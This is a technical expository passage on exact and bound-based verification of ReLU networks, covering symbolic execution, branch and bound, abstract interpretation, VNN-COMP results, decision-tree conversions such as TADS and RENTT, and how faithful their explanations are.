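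The same idea works on a plane, where the pieces are polygons and their corners replace the endpoints. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) uses planes for three tasks, all of which require a list of polygons with one affine function each. If a plane meets about N²/2 regions, as Hanin and Rolnick measured on MNIST, the list for a network with 1,000 neurons has about half a million polygons, however many inputs the network has.

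The first task is to find every input on the plane that leads to a given decision. Within each polygon, the boundary between two classes is a straight line, so a plot of the decisions can be exact instead of a grid of samples. For an ACAS Xu-style aircraft network, Sotoudeh and Thakur plotted the advice for every position of the other aircraft in seconds. Approximate methods gave areas too imprecise to be much use. The exact plot showed that when the intruder is in a certain band behind and to the left of the aircraft, the network advises a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

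The second task is to follow a controller over time. One of the networks balances an inverted pendulum and receives only its angle and angular velocity. The analysis computes which states the system can reach after each step and checks whether the pendulum can drop below the horizontal. It computes the network's pieces once and reuses them at every step. Within the same time limit, it verified significantly more steps than an analysis with Reluplex, and it found a violation of the safety rule in one of three controllers.

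The third task is repair. Changing a weight normally moves the boundaries between pieces, so correcting the network in one place can have unforeseen effects elsewhere. Sotoudeh and Thakur convert the network into one with two copies of its weights. One copy decides which neurons are on, and the other computes the values. If only the second copy changes, the polygons stay where they are and the network remains affine on each one. A linear requirement on the output then holds on a whole polygon if it holds at the corners, so only finitely many points need to be checked. Solving for all the weights with Z3 was too slow, so they adjust one weight at a time. In their aircraft tests, corrections made on one plane of inputs also improved the behaviour on others, but this isn't guaranteed.

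The results are complete and exact on the chosen slice. The pendulum network has only two inputs, so its slice is the entire input space. A two-dimensional slice for the aircraft network fixes the remaining inputs, such as the speeds of the two aircraft, so results for one pair of speeds do not establish anything about other speeds.

### Paths stopped early

A tree can cover the entire input space even if some of its paths end before the last layer. Schlüter and Nolte call this a *partial TADS*. Its leaves may hold the values of different hidden layers, and each leaf stores the number of the next statement to execute. To *progress* a path, the engine executes that statement on the leaf and stores the next number in the new leaf or leaves.

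Suppose an engine explores the right sector of the seven-neuron network to the end and leaves everything else as early as it can. The tree then has five leaves. Three are the finished formulas of the right sector. The fourth stops after the second if statement, where a + 2b > 0 and a − 2b ≤ 0. The fifth, where a + 2b ≤ 0, stops after the first if statement and holds the vector

(0, a − 2b, −a − 2b, −a + 2b).

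At (3, 1), this tree returns the network's output, −4. At (−5, 0), it returns (0, −5, 5, 5) and a pointer to line 4 of the program. Running the rest of the program on that vector gives −8, which agrees with the formula 2a + 2 in the full table.

For every input, a partial TADS gives the exact result of the first r statements, where r depends on the leaf. The tree and the remaining code together still compute the network exactly. On unfinished paths, the analyst has no final formula and can't say anything about the range of outputs. If the engine executes every path to the end, it produces the full TADS.

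Duan and colleagues use bounds to fill this gap. Their just-in-time method, published in October 2025, divides the input space only where a question requires it. It starts with all permitted inputs in a single cell and keeps lower and upper bounds on the network's output in every cell. When the bounds can't settle the question, it adds one hyperplane, such as the one where a neuron switches, and splits only the current cell. It stores the hyperplane in a shared library so that other cells can use it without storing it again.

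The property to be checked is written as a margin g(x) that must not be negative. For a classifier, g can be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The procedure repeatedly takes the cell with the widest gap between its lower and upper bounds on g. If the lower bound is at least 0, the property holds throughout the cell, and the cell needs no further work. If the upper bound is below 0, every input in the cell violates the property. Otherwise, the procedure splits the cell. It stops with a proof, a counterexample or, if its budget runs out, the answer "unknown".

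As printed, the algorithm reports a violation only when the upper bound is negative, so it would get stuck on a cell where g is already a single affine function with values from −1 to 1. The paper's robustness theorem handles such a cell correctly by using a linear program to find the minimum of g. If the minimum is negative, it gives a counterexample.

The bounds are valid whenever the procedure stops, splitting a cell never makes them worse, and they are exact on every cell refined until only one formula remains. After k splits there are at most k + 1 cells. But nothing limits how many splits a proof needs, and the experiments don't show how many are needed in practice. On MNIST, for instance, Duan and colleagues extracted the affine formula at individual test images and measured its steepness. A standard attack succeeded on all of the 50 steepest and on 14 per cent of the 50 flattest.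 This is a useful result about single paths, but it doesn't test how well the method proves properties over large sets of inputs.

### Bounds that cover many paths at once

*Abstract interpretation* is a general method of program analysis that replaces exact sets of values with simpler, larger ones. For a network, it starts with a description of all permitted inputs and computes, layer by layer, a description that includes every value that can occur. If every output in the final set satisfies the property, so does the network. If some outputs don't, the analysis is inconclusive, because the network may never produce them.

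The simplest description is an interval for each neuron. Consider the seven-neuron network with a between −1 and 3 and b between −1 and 2, and the claim that the output never exceeds 0. Symbolic execution of this box would find eight feasible paths: two in the right sector, three in the top, two in the bottom and one in the left. Interval arithmetic takes a single pass:

| Quantity | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
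|---|---|---|
| x₁ = a + 2b | −3 to 7 | 0 to 7 |
| x₂ = a − 2b | −5 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| x₃ = −a − 2b | −7 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| x₄ = −a + 2b | −5 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2 | −2 to 18 | 0 to 18 |
| y₂ = x₁ − 6 | −6 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| y₃ = x₄ − 6 | −6 to −1 | 0 |
| Output = −y₁ + 3y₂ + 3y₃ | −18 to 3 | |

The upper bound is 3, so the claim remains open, although the true maximum is 0. The intervals combine the smallest y₁ with the largest y₂, but both depend on x₁, which can't be small for one and large for the other.

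*Branch and bound* handles such a failure by splitting a neuron, as symbolic execution would, and recomputing the bounds for each half. Here we split the neuron with pre-activation y₂.

- **If it is off**, the output is −y₁ after ReLU, which is at most 0.
- **If it is on**, x₁ is greater than 6. Since the other three terms of y₁ can't be negative, y₁ is greater than 4. The output is then below −4 + 3 · 1 = −1.

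Both halves satisfy the claim, so the proof is finished. The first half contains seven of the eight feasible paths, and the second contains the other one. The search split one of the seven neurons, without determining which neurons in the first layer are on.

#### Why nothing is missed

The two halves together cover every permitted input, and so do the parts after any further split. The search discards a part only when a valid bound proves the property for every input in it, so it accounts for all paths even though it executes few or none of them individually. The same reasoning lets a symbolic execution engine prune a subtree without exploring it.

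If the bounds keep failing, the search eventually fixes the sign of every neuron. The network is affine on the single path that remains, so a linear program gives the exact extreme value of the output. Either the property holds on that path or the program's solution is a counterexample. The number of paths is finite, so the search always ends with the right answer if it has enough time.

Intervals alone would not be enough for this last step. Suppose the claim were that the output in the same box never falls below −8. This is true, since the minimum is −6. On the path in the top sector where only y₁ is positive in the second layer, the output is −(x₁ + x₄ − 2). The intervals allow x₁ = 7 and x₄ = 5 together, so they give a lower bound of −10, even though no neuron is left to split. The linear program uses x₁ + x₄ = 4b and finds −6.

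Branch and bound is therefore complete in a narrower sense than symbolic execution. It decides the property for every permitted input, but it doesn't produce the network's formula on the parts it discards, and checking a different property requires a new search. The problem is also still NP-complete. For some networks, or when the property barely holds, the bounds may not settle the question until the search has visited an exponential number of parts.

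Some verifiers split the input box instead of the neurons. This works well with five inputs but badly with 784, where halving each range once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. The splitting may also continue forever on a property that holds with no margin, because the bounds can approach the true value without reaching it. Splitting neurons avoids that problem because the number of neurons is finite.

#### Tighter bounds

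Tighter bounds mean fewer splits, but each takes longer to compute. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds. A *zonotope* describes all the neurons with shared symbols, so if x₁ = a + 2b and x₄ = −a + 2b, the a cancels when the two are added. *DeepPoly* bounds each neuron above and below by affine functions of other neurons, then substitutes backwards until the bounds depend only on the input.

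The Scepter system works out in advance everything that depends only on the network's architecture, then generates a program that computes the numerical bounds. This makes DeepPoly feasible for two large image classifiers, ResNet50 with 2.94 million neurons and VGG-16 with 13.6 million. The largest network that any of the other DeepPoly implementations in the comparison completed had about 968,000 neurons.

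These networks are far larger than those in the enumeration experiments, where analyzing 64 neurons took hours. But the completed analysis only produces bounds, and for such large networks these may be too loose to prove anything of interest. Computing bounds faster still helps a search that must compute them repeatedly. In a test that used input splitting with a limit of 25 seconds per problem, the procedure proved 68 properties with Scepter that timed out with auto_LiRPA, an older bounding tool.

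### What current verifiers can handle

The star-set verifier nnenum is close to symbolic execution, but it splits sets exactly only where faster approximations fail. It came fourth of eight tools in the 2024 round of the yearly verifier competition (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

Two years later, nnenum came eleventh of thirteen tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. This doesn't show that nnenum got worse, because the score is a sum over all 30 benchmarks and nnenum entered 12 of them. It also ran on ordinary processors, while ten of the other twelve tools used graphics processors.

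α,β-CROWN took first place in both years. It computes linear bounds similar to DeepPoly's and combines them with branch and bound. For a neuron whose input z can be positive or negative, max(0, z) is at least αz for every α between 0 and 1, so each choice of α gives a valid lower bound. The tool adjusts these numbers by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as it can. A second set of numbers, β, accounts for the conditions from earlier splits. Because every choice is valid, the optimisation can stop at any point without invalidating the proof. For smaller networks, the tool can also use mixed-integer programming.

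The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, comes from the same university as nnenum. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote it over two months at its developers' direction. It combines star sets and zonotopes with optimised linear bounds and branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. PyRAT, in third place, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones. NNV, the star-set tool by Tran and colleagues, came fifth. It searches for counterexamples, then tries approximations, and finally uses exact analysis.

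The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks of vastly different sizes, with an average time limit of just under two and a half minutes. The table counts parameters (weights and biases), which usually far outnumber the neurons. For example, an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLUs.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
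| CORA (image classification) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

A tool can enter a benchmark without solving all of its problems. It scores nothing for a problem on which it runs out of time or returns "unknown". The organisers convert its points on each benchmark to a percentage of the best tool's points, so a tool can score 100 and still leave many problems unsolved. They generally don't know the right answers in advance, so a problem that no tool settles stays open.

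Konstantin Kaulen wrote the entry SuperSimple as a baseline that uses bounds without any splitting. It searches for a counterexample by following the gradient, then computes linear bounds once in a basic form and once in an optimised form. If neither proves the property, it stops without an answer. SuperSimple came ninth, ahead of nnenum, though it also entered every benchmark. Kaulen suggests using it to identify benchmarks that have become too easy.

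The competition's organisers validate a counterexample by running the network on it in a fixed software environment, and since 2026 the input has to meet the specification exactly. They have no such test for a claim that a property holds. They count that claim as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, in which case the tool that made the claim loses 150 points, compared with the 10 it would earn for a correct answer. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues also point out that the validity of a counterexample very close to a boundary may still depend on the details of floating-point execution.

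The last table compares the methods. Its guarantees apply to the network over the real numbers and assume that the tool itself is correct.

| Method | What it explores | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| One path (DeepCheck) | The region of one input, with a few free pixels | Exact formula there; attacks are real; a failed search excludes only changes to those pixels within the same pattern |
| Concolic testing (DeepConcolic, NeuroSPF) | Paths chosen to meet a testing goal | Every failure found is real; no proof that others don't exist |
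| Line or plane | Every piece that the slice meets | Complete and exact on the slice, nothing outside it |
| Partial TADS | All inputs, with paths followed to different depths | Exact intermediate values everywhere; final formulas only on finished paths |
| Just-in-time refinement | Cells that a question makes it necessary to split | Valid bounds at any time, exact on fully refined cells; may end with "unknown" |
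| Abstract interpretation without splitting | All patterns together, none individually | A proof is valid for every permitted input; failure to prove is inconclusive |
| Branch and bound on neurons, with exact checks at the end | Only the parts of the tree where bounds fail | The right answer for one property, given enough time; no formulas for discarded parts |

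## What the extracted affine pieces explain

Bound-based verifiers can prove a property without the affine formulas that full symbolic execution extracts. These formulas are therefore worth the extra computation only if they are useful in themselves. Supporters of the approach usually claim that the formulas explain the network, which is easiest to defend for a single input.

### One region as a weighted sum

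On one leaf, each output has the form w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c. The term wᵢxᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and the contributions plus the constant c equal the output exactly. At the input (3, 1), the seven-neuron network computes −2a + 2, so a contributes −6, b contributes nothing, the constant is 2, and the output is −4.

In 2018, Lingyang Chu and colleagues introduced OpenBox, an explanation method based on these affine pieces. Like concolic execution, it takes one input and computes the formula for its region in closed form, and the inequalities that bound the region. All inputs in a region get the same formula, so two nearly identical inputs get different explanations only if a boundary runs between them. Schlüter and colleagues consider OpenBox almost identical to the method in DeepCheck, although Chu and colleagues also examine sets of predictions to find features that separate the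 classes in many of them.

The coefficients and constant of an affine piece apply only where its inequalities hold. At (3, 1), b has the coefficient 0, but raising b from 1 to 2 changes the output from −4 to −3, because the input crosses into another region at b = 1.5. The constant, 2, would be the output at (0, 0) if that point were in the same region, but it lies in a different one, where the network returns 0.

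Most common explanation methods don't use regions. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats the network as a black box. It alters the input at random, runs the network on the altered versions and fits a simple, usually linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. SHAP also runs the model on altered inputs, but divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. Both work on any model, including those with smooth activations. Schlüter and colleagues object that a small sample can miss important behaviour and that a linear fit can have large, uncontrolled errors.

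The two kinds of explanation can give very different slopes for the function |x|. At x = 0.1 the exact slope is 1, but a straight line fitted between −0.4 and 0.6, with equal weight everywhere, has a slope of about 0.3. The exact formula is right at 0.1 but wrong for every negative number in that range, while the fitted line describes the average trend and is wrong almost everywhere. A user needs the exact formula to know what the network computed, but may prefer something like the fitted line to see how the output tends to change nearby.

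OpenBox also has less of an advantage over gradient methods than over LIME. Gradient-based saliency maps highlight the pixels with the largest derivatives. Inside a region, these maps are exact because the derivatives are the formula's coefficients, although Schlüter and colleagues describe the maps as linear approximations. Symbolic execution adds the constant and, more importantly, the set of inputs for which the coefficients hold.

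### Comparing two networks

With a complete tree, an analyst can also ask about all inputs at once. Often only the predicted class matters, and the answer can then be much simpler than the list of leaves. Suppose the seven-neuron network raises an alarm whenever its output is above 0. Five of its 13 leaves contain such inputs, and together these form a single area, which consists of all points above a bent line:

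- b = 4.25 where |a| is at most 2.5;
- b = 8 − 1.5|a| where |a| is between 2.5 and 4;
- b = (16 − |a|)/6 where |a| is larger.

Schlüter and colleagues call such a description a *class characterisation*. They construct it by composing the network's TADS (the decision structure with affine functions at its leaves) with a small TADS that returns 1 for values of at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

Schlüter and colleagues demonstrate this on a continuous version of XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network must return about 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and about 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training determines its values elsewhere in the unit square. A network with two neurons can meet the requirement by computing |x − y|, but they could only train a good solution with a much larger network. They trained two networks of the same size with different settings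 and compared the results.

Subtracting one tree from another works like composition, except that the copied tests stay unchanged, because both trees receive the same input, and each new leaf holds the difference of the two formulas. Each remaining path corresponds to the overlap of a region from one network with a region from the other. The two networks are equivalent exactly when every feasible leaf of the difference is zero. Checking this takes time at most proportional to the product of the two region counts.

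Two hand-made solutions to XOR make the procedure easy to follow. One is |x − y|. The other is

max(0, x + y) − 2·max(0, x + y − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x + y goes from 0 to 1, and falls back to 0 as x + y goes from 1 to 2. Each has two affine pieces on the square, with the break along a diagonal. The difference has four pieces, one in each of the triangles between the diagonals: 2y, 2x, 2 − 2x and 2 − 2y. It equals twice the distance to the nearest edge. The two functions therefore agree on the whole edge of the square and differ by 1 at its centre.

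Small differences often don't matter, so Schlüter and colleagues also compute the amount by which two networks f and g differ beyond a tolerance ε:

max(0, f − g − ε) + max(0, g − f − ε).

For the hand-made pair and ε = 0.3, this is positive exactly in the square where both coordinates lie between 0.15 and 0.85. For the two trained networks, it was positive in only eight regions, all near the centre. The structure for the full difference had roughly twice as many nodes as the structure for either network, far below the worst case.

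When Schlüter and colleagues applied the threshold of 0.5, the trained networks assigned the same class near the centre, although their values differed most there. They disagreed along the lines that separate the classes, where even a small difference in value can change the label. The hand-made functions return 0 and 1 at the centre, so they disagree there as well. A solver that only decides equivalence would have returned one input on which the networks differ, whereas the difference structure describes all such inputs and how much the networks differ on each.

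### A case study on handwritten digits

XOR has two inputs, while an MNIST image has 784. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* applies the method to MNIST to prove robustness, meaning that no change of at most ε to each pixel alters the predicted class. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Restrict the tree to the permitted images by adding their limits as tests at the root and deleting every path that contradicts them.
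2. Extend each leaf with comparisons that find the largest class score.
3. Check which classes remain. The network is robust around the image exactly when all feasible paths end in the class of the original image.

If the check fails, the paths to other classes describe all the images that break the property, and an optimiser can search those images for the one closest to the original. The verifiers in the yearly competition usually return a single counterexample.

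The direct procedure works only for quite small MNIST networks, partly because the number of inputs limits how many regions a layer can have. A layer of 30 neurons can have about a billion regions with 784 inputs, but at most 174,437 with five. The paper attributes the difficulty to the volume of the permitted set, which is proportional to ε⁷⁸⁴, but this volume is tiny when ε is small, so it can't be the whole reason.

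The case study therefore reduces the number of inputs with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most, called its principal components. An image can be summarised by k numbers, its coordinates along the first k components, and a linear map turns these numbers back into an approximate image. Both steps are affine, so they can be added to a TADS without creating new branches.

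PCA can be used to limit the search for attacks to images that differ from the original only along the first k components. As with the planes in the previous section, a failed search does not rule out attacks that change the image in other ways.

The other way is to change the network. Every image first passes through the k coordinates, either because a PCA step compresses and reconstructs it before the original network receives it, or because a new network learns to classify the coordinates directly. The analysis then has only k inputs, and its result extends to all 784 pixels. The argument is short. Let p be one of the principal components, a vector of length 1. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the coordinate along p changes by at most

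ε · (|p₁| + … + |p₇₈₄|),

and for a vector of length 1 the sum in brackets is at most √784 = 28. If δ is the largest such bound over the k components, and the class stays the same whenever each coordinate changes by at most δ, then no permitted change to the pixels can alter it. (The printed theorem leaves out the factor ε in its definition of δ.)

A network may be robust even when this method can't prove it, because the box of coordinates can contain combinations that no permitted image produces. One change to the pixels rarely pushes every coordinate to its limit. For ε = 0.01, the analysis must in the worst case cover changes of up to 0.28 in every coordinate.

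The proof also applies only to the changed network. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* argues that this is acceptable because a trained network has no value beyond its accuracy, so a modified network that is almost as accurate and easier to verify is just as good. This is reasonable for someone who can still choose which network to deploy, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to assess one already in use. The paper reports only a small loss of accuracy from training on the reduced inputs, but acknowledges that TADS do not yet scale as well as the best verifiers.

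### Neural networks as decision trees

A TADS can be a tree, so the earlier proof of completeness and exactness shows that every ReLU network computes the same function as some decision tree. In this sense, the title claim of Caglar Aytekin's 2022 paper, *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, is correct for ReLU networks. The paper extends the claim to networks with any activation function, but a finite tree can only approximate a network with a smooth activation.

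Although the tree computes the same function as the network, it is harder to read than the decision trees people draw. In a bank's tree, each test might use one feature, such as an applicant's income or other debts. A test in a network's tree compares a weighted sum of all the features with a constant, and in an image classifier this sum can have 784 terms. The tests can't be rewritten with one feature each, because a finite number of single-feature tests can't reproduce even one slanted boundary exactly.

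The tree can also be exponentially larger than the network, so for some networks the original is the better explanation. For the tent network with 20 neurons, the tree needs at least 1,024 leaves. Those leaves all come from one repeated fold, which is obvious from the network's ten identical layers but hard to recognise in a list of 1,024 formulas.

### RENTT

In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) address the size problem with an algorithm called RENTT. They found earlier conversions either impractical or incomplete (some left out bias terms, for example). Their theory also covers convolutional and recurrent networks, but their program handles only fully connected ones.

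RENTT builds only the paths that the data use. It works through the network layer by layer:

1. Run all the training examples through the layer and record their activation patterns so far.
2. Keep one node for each pattern that occurs and discard all others.
3. For each node, multiply the layers' matrices to get the affine function of the original input that applies there.

In the terms of the previous section, this is concolic execution of every training example, with the shared beginnings of paths stored once. The tree has no more leaves than there are examples, however many neurons the network has. On those examples, it reproduces the network's output up to machine precision. A new input may have an activation pattern that none of the examples had, and the tree then has no path for it. The program can add one only if it still has the original network. Monke and colleagues say that removing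 only impossible patterns would give a tree valid for every input, but would take significantly more computation.

They compared RENTT with Nguyen and colleagues' 2020 exact conversion method on small networks for three standard classification datasets. They fitted curves to the measurements to estimate how the required computing resources grow with the number of hidden neurons, N.

| | RENTT | Earlier algorithm |
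|---|---|---|
| Running time grows like | N^1.3 to N^1.5 | N^18.9 to N^19.0 |
| Memory grows like | N^1.7 to N^1.9 | N^8.6 to N^8.7 |
| Estimated time for 10,000 neurons | 3 to 30 minutes | over 10⁴⁹ years |
| Estimated memory for 10,000 neurons | 31 to 630 GB | over 10²³ GB |

The experiments ran on a machine with 96 GB of memory, and the last two rows extrapolate the curves far beyond the networks tested. RENTT's advantage is still real, but it comes from leaving out the parts of the input space that contain no training examples, and those parts may be the important ones for a safety question.

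The partial tree records how many examples follow each path, so an engineer can see which regions the network learned from few examples. In some experiments, a network with ReLUs applied a single affine formula to the whole dataset, which suggests that a linear model would have been enough.

#### Comparison with attribution methods

Monke and colleagues consider the trees too complex to understand directly, so they summarise them as feature importances. They distinguish a feature's *effect*, its coefficient in a given region, from its *contribution*, the coefficient times the feature's value. They use both values as the ground truth when comparing other methods.

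On networks trained to compute |x|, RENTT gave the correct effects of −1 and 1. SHAP and BreakDown gave the same contributions as RENTT after an adjustment for their different baseline. BreakDown fixes the features one after another and records how the average prediction changes. LIME's results changed with its settings. The methods disagreed much more on real data, where relative errors between RENTT and the other local methods ranged from 153 to 549 per cent on regression tasks and from about 1,700 to 10,400 per cent on classification tasks.

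These percentages make the other methods look more wrong than they are. Monke and colleagues left the baselines unadjusted in this comparison because they regard a method's baseline as part of its explanation. In addition, RENTT's formulas for classification give the scores before the final softmax. If the other methods explained the probabilities, as they often do, part of the gap is a difference of scale.

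The comparison of global importances has a similar problem. For the function 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, RENTT gave x₁ an effect of 4, while a method called Shapley effects gave it 0.057, about 17 times its value for x₂. Monke and colleagues conclude that Shapley effects exaggerate the most important feature. But the method divides the variance of the output among the inputs, and if the inputs vary independently and by equal amounts, a coefficient four times as large produces 16 times the variance. A ratio of 17 is therefore about what the method should give.

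Rankings are a fairer test because they don't depend on scale. Krippendorff's α measures agreement and is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Between RENTT and Shapley effects, it was above 0.8 on five of eight datasets and 0.196, 0.005 and −0.410 on the other three. The lowest value came from the largest network, which had 96 hidden neurons.

Monke and colleagues also applied the existing methods to each network and to its tree, and found that a method could give very different feature importances for the two. BreakDown's results differed by 226 per cent on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. The researchers take this as evidence that the methods depend on how a model is implemented. But the differences could also arise because these methods run the model on altered inputs, where a tree built only from observed patterns might not match the network.

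RENTT's global summary loses the exactness of the pieces by averaging their effects over regions. Each region gets the same weight, whether it holds one example or a thousand. For |x|, the only feature has effects of −1 and 1 in the two regions, so its average effect by this formula is zero.

### Faithfulness and readability

Defenders of exact decomposition argue that an explanation must be *faithful*, meaning it describes what the model computes. Schlüter and colleagues know of no common explanation method with guarantees strong enough for safety-critical use. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. She concluded that people should use simple models from the start for important decisions. Her objection applies to a TADS, which equals the model and is usually much bigger.

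The case for calling a TADS an explanation rests on a survey's remark that people find decision trees and linear models easy to understand. Zachary Lipton had already challenged this assumption in 2016, arguing that a deep tree or a linear model with very many features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

For an image network, the formula at a single leaf can be almost as long as the whole network. A fully connected network with the layer sizes of DeepCheck's MNIST network has 8,180 weights and biases, and the formula at one leaf has 7,850 coefficients and constants. A leaf of an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, needs only six numbers per score and is easy to read, but there may be 20 billion leaves.

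Small regions are a separate problem. Hanin and Rolnick found about one region per neuron along a line through the origin and an image. If that also holds for a network with a million neurons, a slight change in the image's brightness could cross thousands of boundaries. The formula for the original image would still be exact there, but it would apply to little besides that image. This matters less if neighbouring regions have similar formulas, but in the seven-neuron network the coefficients jump from (−2, 0) to (1, 6) when one neuron in the right sector switches on.

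A program can search the leaves of a difference structure to establish that two networks never differ by more than 0.3, without anyone having to read the structure. Exactness is essential for this use, while length only adds computing time. Poor readability is a much stronger objection when a person is supposed to understand the result. Monke and colleagues ran no user study, and they say one is needed to find out whether the theoretical soundness of their explanations benefits anyone.

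### Grouping regions into larger units

If single regions are too small and too numerous, they can be combined. A class characterisation combines them without error because it ignores only the differences that don't affect the class. Schlüter and colleagues note that describing one class at a time usually gives much smaller structures. They also hope to simplify the pieces that come from noise in training while keeping track of the error. But they point out that this is circular, because one needs the structure to find out how to shrink it but can't build it without shrinking it first.

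In 2020, Agus Sudjianto and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the regions that contain data and merging them into fewer local linear models. The merged model no longer equals the original network.

Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed a broader version of the idea in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as do many combinations of neurons, which correspond to directions in a hidden layer's activation space. The paper proposes using regions of that space as the basic units instead. There are far too many regions to examine individually, so the researchers studied groups of neighbouring regions, which should process their inputs in similar ways. In image classifiers and language models, they found groups with a single recognisable meaning where directions had several. They also found that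 region boundaries are denser where the meaning of the inputs changes.

These results suggest that regions carry information about meaning, but a group of regions has no single affine formula, and someone still has to judge what the group means. Language models with smooth activations also have no exact division into regions.

Much of the later work returned to directions. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, and a team at Anthropic published results on *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Many of the directions are easy to label, and the method works on language models. But the sum doesn't reproduce the activations exactly, so even clearly labeled directions can leave out part of what the model computes.
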